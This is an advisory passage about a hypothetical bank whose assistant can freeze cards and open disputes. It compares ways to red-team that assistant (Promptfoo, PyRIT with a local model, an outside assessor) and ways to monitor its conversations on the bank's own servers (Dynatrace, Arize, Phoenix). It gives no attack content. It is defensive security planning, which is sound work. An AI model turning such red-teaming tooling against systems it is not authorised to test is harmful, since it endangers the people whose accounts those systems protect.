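A hypothetical bank has an assistant that can freeze cards and open payment disputes. The bank's policy is to keep customer data in its own data centres. It already runs Dynatrace on its own servers and has a security team.

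Data location requirements rule out most hosted products for live traffic. Testing with invented customers is less sensitive, but the attacks and replies would still reveal how the bank's defences work. Promptfoo lets users turn off remote generation, but the bank would then lose the attacks that need Promptfoo's servers, and according to its documentation, the setting does not guarantee network isolation. Promptfoo's Enterprise On-Prem version runs every plugin inside the customer's network, but the bank would have to negotiate the price. Alternatively, the security team could write campaigns in PyRIT and generate the attacks with a model on the bank's own machines.

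The assistant's actions are risky enough to justify doing some of both. If the bank's model comes from OpenAI, PyRIT also provides a check independent of the model's supplier. An outside assessor should attack the assistant before the bank gives it a new power, such as refunding disputed payments.

The bank's Dynatrace contract makes consolidation tempting, but the bank first needs to know whether Arize's product will run on its servers. Aboud1 asked this on Dynatrace's user forum, in *Arize AX AI Acquisition & Integration Roadmap for Dynatrace Managed Environments*, on behalf of teams with strict isolation rules. The bank should get the answer in writing.

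In the meantime, the bank can keep Dynatrace for response times and errors, and run Phoenix on its own servers for conversations and judge scores. Dynatrace says that the same OpenInference tracing code works with both Phoenix and its full platform, so the bank could consolidate later without rewriting much. It should still send the traces through its own collector, and avoid a three-year contract for any product that has just changed owners.
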